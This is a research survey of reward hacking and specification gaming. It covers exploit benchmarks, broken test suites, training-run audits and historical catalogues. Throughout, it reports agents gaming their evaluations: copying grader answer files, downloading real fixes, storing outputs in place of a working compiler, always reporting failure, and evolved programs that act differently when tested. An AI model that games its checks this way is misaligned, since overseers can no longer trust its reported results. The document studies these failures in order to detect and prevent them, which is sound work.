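Nobody knows how many exploits these benchmarks contain, so nobody can calculate what share of them an audit found. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated file system to a collection of text games. The file system contains temptations such as a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's source code, or the opponent's private instructions. Software records each time an agent uses one, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions.

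Across 12 models, agents used a planted exploit in 17.2% of sessions on average. The rate was 34.8% for bugs in the code but 3.8% for tampering with the opponent's instructions. A model's behaviour with one exploit poorly predicted its behaviour with another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions and opened the hidden solution in 10%, while Grok 4.1 Fast read the instructions in 25.7% and opened the solution in 56.3%. In separate experiments, agents generally cheated more as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not stop it.

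*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) builds shortcuts into longer office-like tasks. In one, an agent has to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. The folder also contains an answer file meant only for the grader, and OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from it in two steps. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple precautions, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the average share from about 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks.

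These rates measure the agents more than the objectives, since every model had the same opportunities to cheat. An agent that never cheats may have overlooked the exploit or declined to use it. Planted exploits could also test a diversity-seeking search, by counting how many it finds, but neither benchmark has done this. A search that finds many planted exploits might still miss real flaws, because a designer can plant only the kinds of exploit that somebody has already imagined.

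Thaman also describes ImpossibleBench, whose tests no legitimate solution can pass. Any program that passes must therefore be an exploit, so no judge is needed.

A judge is often necessary, and current models are imperfect at the job. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 records of agents doing machine-learning research. In 41 the agent cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the cheating afterwards. The task is to identify the hacking commands, and a typical record has only one among 264 commands. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. This result matters for any search that relies on a model to pick out the exploits in a large archive, although HackBench does not test whether graders are sound.

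### Tests that reject correct work

A test suite can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of tasks that models often failed, covering 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench Pro are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to requirements that are too strict, too vague or misleading.

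Such tests would distort a measurement based on spread. Suppose the description asks for an error message and the test requires the exact wording in the reference. Fewer patches pass, but many correct patches score below one that happens to match the wording. The objective looks more tightly specified when it is misspecified, as with the bonus in the vase example. A single suite can have both faults, rejecting correct patches over a detail and accepting wrong ones because it doesn't test the behavior they get wrong.

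Correcting one fault can easily introduce the other. When Rajan used a language model to write tests that block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference. A model judge did not reliably detect this problem. In a run without an automatic check against the reference, it marked 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

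Checking every new test against the reference removes the worst of these errors. Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. But a test that the reference passes can still reject other correct solutions. Zhong and colleagues had this problem on KernelBench, where they saved time by using the reference in place of the solver. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code along with the real exploits, and the check missed this because the reference never used that method.

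## What catalogues of specification gaming show

Researchers have published several collections of specification gaming. The exploits in them are real, unlike those that benchmark designers plant, and in most cases somebody has worked out what went wrong. The collections can't show how common gaming is, but researchers can use each case to ask whether a diversity-seeking search would have found the exploit, and whether its archive would have stored the exploit separately from policies that do the intended task.

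### Four collections

The best-known list is a public spreadsheet that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, started in 2018. She merged several shorter lists and invited submissions through a form. The list began with 30 examples and had about 60 by 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues described it. A copy from 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from a 2021 paper. Each row has a title, a short description, authors and links. The sources range from published experiments to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors on its back.

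For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked evolutionary computation mailing lists for first-hand stories. They chose 32 of the 90 submissions, and the people behind the chosen stories became co-authors. Two of the paper's four categories cover badly chosen scores and software bugs, and the other two cover legitimate solutions that nobody expected and parallels with biology.

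Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, appeared in August 2026 and covers machine learning more widely. Of its 26 cases, 16 are newly documented and 10 come from papers, interviews and blog posts. The compilers put out a public call and approached researchers whose stories they had heard informally. They mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. Like the first collection, it goes beyond exploits, and includes AlphaGo's Move 37.

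The three catalogues overlap. Fourteen of the 62 spreadsheet entries cite Lehman and colleagues, and six describe cases that are also in the 2026 collection, so adding up the totals would count some exploits twice. Ecologists' method of estimating a population's size from the overlap between two independent samples would not work here, because the compilers drew on one another's work.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They audited the training records every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They searched for signs such as agents reading the grader's files, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what these did. In all, they made 305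 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows the faults they classed as reward hacks.

| Fault | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| A program meant to be written from scratch hands its work to an existing tool | 15 |
| Files, code history or the network contain the solution | 14 |
| The reward favours the wrong thing, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
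| The submission stores the answers to known inputs | 2 |

One repository can appear in several rows. Many of the other fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks and similar problems, so 305 is not a count of exploits. The 60 are environments that leaked information, whether or not an agent used it.

### Six cases

These six cases cover a simulator bug, a deceived evaluator, a leaked answer and three less obvious faults.

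| Task | Intended behaviour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Landing an aircraft | Brake smoothly | The program applied a force too large for the simulator to store |
| Grasping an object | Hold it | The robot hand hovered in front of the camera |
| Fixing a bug | Write a patch | The agent downloaded the project's own fix |
| Writing a C compiler | Translate any C program | The submission looked up stored outputs |
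| Writing a graphics driver | Accept valid code and reject invalid code | The driver rejected everything |
| Walking on six legs | Use some of the feet | The robot walked on its elbows |

The aircraft case dates from 1997, when Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop planes on an aircraft carrier. The objective rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost immediately, programs earned nearly perfect scores, even with heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. A descriptor based on the recorded force would group these programs with the gentlest landings, while one based on the brake pressure they requested would probably separate them. Evolution found this exploit without any reward for diversity. A diversity-seeking search could have helped by also keeping a program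 that stopped planes gently without the overflow, as MAP-Elites kept the intended solution in Rocks and Diamonds.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world because the underlying fault is a false assumption about the environment, which designers of real systems can also make. The designer of a traffic system, for example, might assume that its software has no security holes.

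In the 2017 grasping task, people watched pairs of short video clips, all showing the scene from one angle, and chose the clip that looked closer to success. The simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, and people approved of this because it looked like a grasp. Any descriptor computed from the same video could also fail to distinguish hovering from grasping. A second camera or a sensor for contact between the fingers and the object would distinguish them.

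Ordinary reinforcement learning also reached this exploit, and the original researchers fixed it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A diversity-seeking search would be harder to run here, because it may need scores for many thousands of policies and people can't watch them all. A reward model trained on people's choices could score the policies instead, but the search would then also find policies that the model wrongly scores highly and a person wouldn't.

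The leaked answer comes from OpenSWE, one of the environments that Zarov and colleagues audited. Agents had to fix a bug and pass hidden tests, but the project's saved history included the real fix. After the team removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

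A descriptor based on the patch's behaviour can't distinguish a downloaded fix from one the agent wrote itself, because the downloaded fix may well be correct. Comparing patches with the reference solution, which exposed many wrong patches in the coding audits, would fail for the same reason. The descriptor has to record how the agent worked, including which commands it ran and which websites it contacted. A search could easily find this exploit, but only if its agents had network access, so an auditor has to give them the same access that agents will have in training.

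Agents in the compiler task could see the test programs, so the environment also graded each compiler on copies with different names and spacing, as some protection against stored answers. The sandbox contained gcc, an existing compiler, because the task needed it for later steps. One agent ran gcc on the visible programs and stored the outputs in a table, indexed in a way that ignored names and spacing. The table gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

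On those tests, the table behaves like a perfect compiler. The pass rate on new programs is the descriptor that would separate them. When the team rewrote the test programs more thoroughly, for instance by adding redundant brackets, the table missed 98.6% of the rewritten programs. A search that makes small random edits would be unlikely to find this exploit, because the program scores no higher until it can both store an output and find it again, but a search that uses a capable language model to write whole programs could find it, as this agent did.

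The graphics driver had to compile shaders, which are small programs that help draw an image. In 93% of the visible compilation tests, the correct result was a failure. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from reporting failure every time. The best honest driver scored 0.37. Recording the pass rates on valid and invalid shaders separately would expose the exploit. An auditor can also find it without a search by submitting a driver that always reports failure.

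Zarov and colleagues recommend checking that constant, empty and do-nothing submissions score about zero. One formula that achieves this for constant answers is Youden's J,

J = (share of valid cases correct) + (share of invalid cases correct) − 1.

Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives a score of zero both for always reporting failure (0 + 1 − 1) and for flipping a coin (0.5 + 0.5 − 1). A cryptography environment had multiplied the two shares instead, so a constant answer still scored zero but a coin flip scored 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A simulated guesser would have scored about 12,200 there, eight times as much as a partial reference implementation.

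The six-legged robot is the only one of these cases that came from a diversity-seeking search. Its designers wanted many ways of walking so that the robot could adapt if a leg broke. They described each gait by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground, and used MAP-Elites to find the fastest gait for each combination of fractions. They expected to find no gait without foot contact, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on the robot's purpose, since walking upside down might be fine for a robot carrying nothing but useless for one carrying a load.

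Diversity-seeking searches also produced two similar results. One search used a robot arm with a disabled gripper and found ways to force the gripper open by hitting a box. The other, which *AI Finds A Way* describes, trained a humanoid robot after researchers removed the rule that ended a run when the robot's torso dropped too low. The robot fell over and slid along on its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground.

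In each case, the search did something that the designers had thought impossible. This suggests a simple check for other archives. Before the search starts, the investigator marks the cells that no acceptable policy should be able to reach, and afterwards inspects any policies in those cells first. This requires knowing only what ought to be impossible, which is easier than imagining the exploit. But the check can't catch an exploit that shares a cell with legitimate policies, as the aircraft program would under a descriptor based on recorded force.

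### Exploits that corrupt the archive

A search can also game its own measure of diversity. ACES, a system described in the 2026 collection, used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label each puzzle with the skills it required. The labels determined each puzzle's cell in the archive. In one experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described simple, unrelated code as requiring advanced skills, and the second model repeated those descriptions in its labels. Most of the cells filled up, but this high coverage was little evidence of diversity. Hiding the comments from the labelling model solved the problem.

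In Rainbow Teaming, the problem was an unreliable score. The system used MAP-Elites to search for varied prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and its archive kept the prompts whose answers a classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Some prompts were so unusual that the classifier misjudged safe answers as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers with one another, which was harder to exploit.

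Anyone who uses language models to score and label policies could have both problems at once. The measured spread would then partly reflect the models' mistakes. A person could roughly estimate how much by reading a random sample of cells.

An exploit can also change the scores of other policies. GenProg, an early system for repairing software by evolution, compared each program's output with correct output stored in files. One program deleted those files, and every program in the population then received a perfect score. An archive built from these scores would accept any broken program as high-scoring, so a single exploit could make the objective appear to allow almost any policy. FunSearch, a more recent system that evolves mathematical programs, found the correct answer in memory and altered it. To prevent such interference, the investigator should run every candidate in a fresh copy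 of the environment and keep the answers outside it.

### Testing a search on known exploits

A catalogue could also measure how good a search is at finding exploits. The test would work as follows:

1. Rebuild an old objective and its environment, including the original fault.
2. Set the minimum score using an example of the intended behaviour.
3. Run the search with a fixed budget and no hints, and repeat it from several random seeds.
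4. Count how many of the known exploits appear in the archive.
5. Give ordinary training the same budget and count again.

None of the four collections reports such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one. The hockey experiment came close by rediscovering some known exploits, but its detection rate is unknown.

Rebuilding the old objectives would take some work because the spreadsheet doesn't record scores, search budgets, software versions or failed attempts. A tester would have to get these from the original papers or their authors. Some cases are practically impossible to rebuild. In one, an evolutionary search for a circuit that produced a steady signal instead found a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. Repeating that experiment would require similar hardware and the same interference.

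In the Atari game Q*bert, an evolutionary algorithm found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing to the next level and kept awarding points. This raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers hadn't known about the bug, although people had been playing it for decades. A descriptor that recorded the level reached would separate this exploit from ordinary play with a similar score.

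Objectives that were revised to close a loophole are especially useful for testing a search, because one experiment can supply several tests. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some earned high scores by being tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Creatures with a heavy head on a long pole then kicked the foot of the pole upwards and toppled into a somersault, and their scores were nearly ten times as high. A search meant to measure what an objective leaves open should find the towers under the original score and the somersaults under the revised one.

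Even a good result would give an imprecise estimate of the recovery rate. If a search recovered 14 of 20 exploits, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. Recovering all 20 would rule out only rates below 86%. Both calculations assume the 20 exploits are a random sample of all exploits, which no catalogue provides.

The tester's knowledge could also make the search look better than it is. Someone who has read about the aircraft landing will think to record brake pressure. To avoid this, the descriptors should come from a person who has read only the original task description.

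The comparison with ordinary training is essential because ordinary training or evolution found most of the exploits in these catalogues. A diversity-seeking search could recover all of them without improving on ordinary training. A more useful measure is how many exploits it finds that ordinary training misses on the same budget. The catalogues contain few of these, so they are better for identifying a poor search than for showing that a good one is worth using. Exploits that aren't in any catalogue should also count in a search's favour, but a person would have to confirm them.

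Contamination becomes a problem when the search uses a language model, because the model has probably read about the Q*bert bug and may reproduce it from memory. Zarov and colleagues suspected similar recall in an environment where agents bet on past cricket matches. The agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by well-calibrated market odds, which is consistent with the model remembering some results. In an insurance simulator, the team altered historical storm records so that the model couldn't recognise particular years.

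A recovery test could disguise its tasks in the same way, or use only exploits discovered after the model's training cutoff. Small networks trained from scratch avoid the problem, but they may be too weak to find the exploits that matter. Disguising a task doesn't remove general knowledge. A model that has read about GenProg may try deleting answer files wherever it finds them. That knowledge helps in a real audit, and is misleading only when someone uses the recovery rate to predict how well the search would find unfamiliar kinds of exploit.

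### What the catalogues leave out

None of the collections can show how often agents game objectives in general, because none lists a representative set of objectives that agents optimised without gaming. Sixty-two cases could have come from a hundred experiments or a million. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually publish only the final, working version of an experiment and treat earlier exploits as a nuisance. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how often their algorithms surprise them.

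The Avalon-M1 log gives rates for some environments. In one, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with that score. These rates come from one model partway through training, so they are weak evidence about other models or objectives. They also show a weakness of measuring spread. Nearly a quarter of the sessions had the same score because of a serious fault, so a cluster like this deserves inspection even though it contains little variety.

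Catalogues of specification gaming overrepresent striking cases. Lehman and colleagues call their collection a "greatest hits", and contributors to the 2026 sequel were asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators. Such collections may leave out common faults that make dull stories. In the Avalon-M1 log, the most common reward-hacking fault, feedback that revealed answers or hidden tests, affected 60 repositories, while the category that includes a more striking case, the compiler with a table of answers, affected only two. An auditor who relied on anecdotes to decide what to check first could easily start with a rare fault.

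A catalogue also contains only the exploits that somebody noticed. Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good for such a hard problem, and Krcah found the somersaults when he watched the high-scoring creatures. An exploit that scores the same as the intended behaviour, like breaking the vase in the grid example, gives nobody a reason to investigate. The catalogues therefore probably overrepresent misspecified objectives relative to those that are only underspecified.

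Exploits that disappear under testing are even harder to notice. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying computer programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria noticed only because copying rates outside the test kept rising. After he varied the inputs, the programs evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up their copying, so a program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing. A search run only inside Ofria's test could have missed the faster copying, because both its scores and its descriptors would have come from the test.
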